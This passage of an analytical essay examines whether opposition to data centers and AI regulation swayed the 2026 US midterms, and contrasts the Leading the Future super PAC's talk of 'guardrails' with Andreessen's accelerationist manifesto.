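An August survey described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) comes closest to separating the two influences. Of the 1,000 adults surveyed, 65% opposed data centers in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. That suggests the issue moved some votes, but one survey can't rule out that people who had already chosen a Democrat then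 adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

The ballot measures avoid the problem of party, since voters could choose a Republican for Congress and still restrict data centers. But they are poor evidence about the doctrine, because much of the opposition to data centers isn't about AI. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers. The first three complaints would apply equally to a smelter. Someone who uses and admires chatbots could still vote against a data center because they expect it to drain the local reservoir.

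Accelerationists can fairly reply that chatbots need data centers, and that if every town refuses to host them, people who enjoy the technology will together have slowed it down without intending to. This is a real conflict between what people like and what they vote for. But it concerns who bears the costs, and a developer who paid for the water and lowered the neighbors' bills might resolve some of it. Those concessions would not affect rules that require companies to test their models.

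The national swing probably explains most of the results in which a party was on the ballot, and local costs explain much of the vote on data centers. Neither explanation is evidence that the public was as sympathetic as Andreessen described. Republicans would have lost many of these races anyway because of the swing, but that doesn't show that voters wanted fewer rules for AI. The two thirds who expected more harm than good from AI are hard to persuade to support speeding it up.

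Researchers could learn more from candidates of the same party. They could take Republicans in similar districts, some who opposed regulating AI and some who supported it, and compare each one's result with Trump's in the same district two years earlier. If the Republicans who supported regulation kept more of Trump's voters, AI policy affected the vote independently of party.

### Responsible policies and the manifesto's enemies

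Leading the Future's launch statement of August 2025, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), promised to "make sure innovation wins" and to oppose anyone "unduly constraining or delaying" AI in the United States. By June 2026 Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, was calling for a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails that protect the safety of kids, users, and communities". In September his colleague Zac Moffatt spoke of "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities". Andreessen, who supplied much of the group's money along with his firm and Horowitz, had listed "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the enemies in his manifesto.

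The network's tone has changed less since the launch than it seems, because in August 2025 it already favored "sensible guardrails" while aiming to counter "doomer" voices (SiliconANGLE (2025)). Its position is far from the manifesto's at both dates. The word "unduly" hides much of that difference, because someone who believes that any delay causes deaths can consider every delay undue, while a voter who wants drug-style testing for AI can agree that nobody should delay it without a good reason.

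One explanation is that the strategists expected voters to dislike the doctrine. Fairshake also left crypto out of its advertisements, so avoiding the subject is partly a habit of such groups. But that habit doesn't explain why the strategists would promise strong guardrails when they do mention AI. They probably make that promise because they think voters want it.

The network's language may also reflect what its members could agree on. Brockman, Conway and Perplexity never signed the manifesto, and a coalition that includes Democrats can't easily campaign against social responsibility. The network's policy was also milder than the doctrine. Leading the Future supported the final version of the RAISE Act, although only after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Someone who thought all deceleration was murder would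 have to oppose even the weaker law.

Andreessen can believe every word of the manifesto and still pay for a campaign with more modest aims, as most ideologues do when they enter politics. But nobody learns the doctrine from the campaign, and some of the politicians it helped now describe technology much as the cautious public does. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the network's top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails", and he said after his election that AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids".
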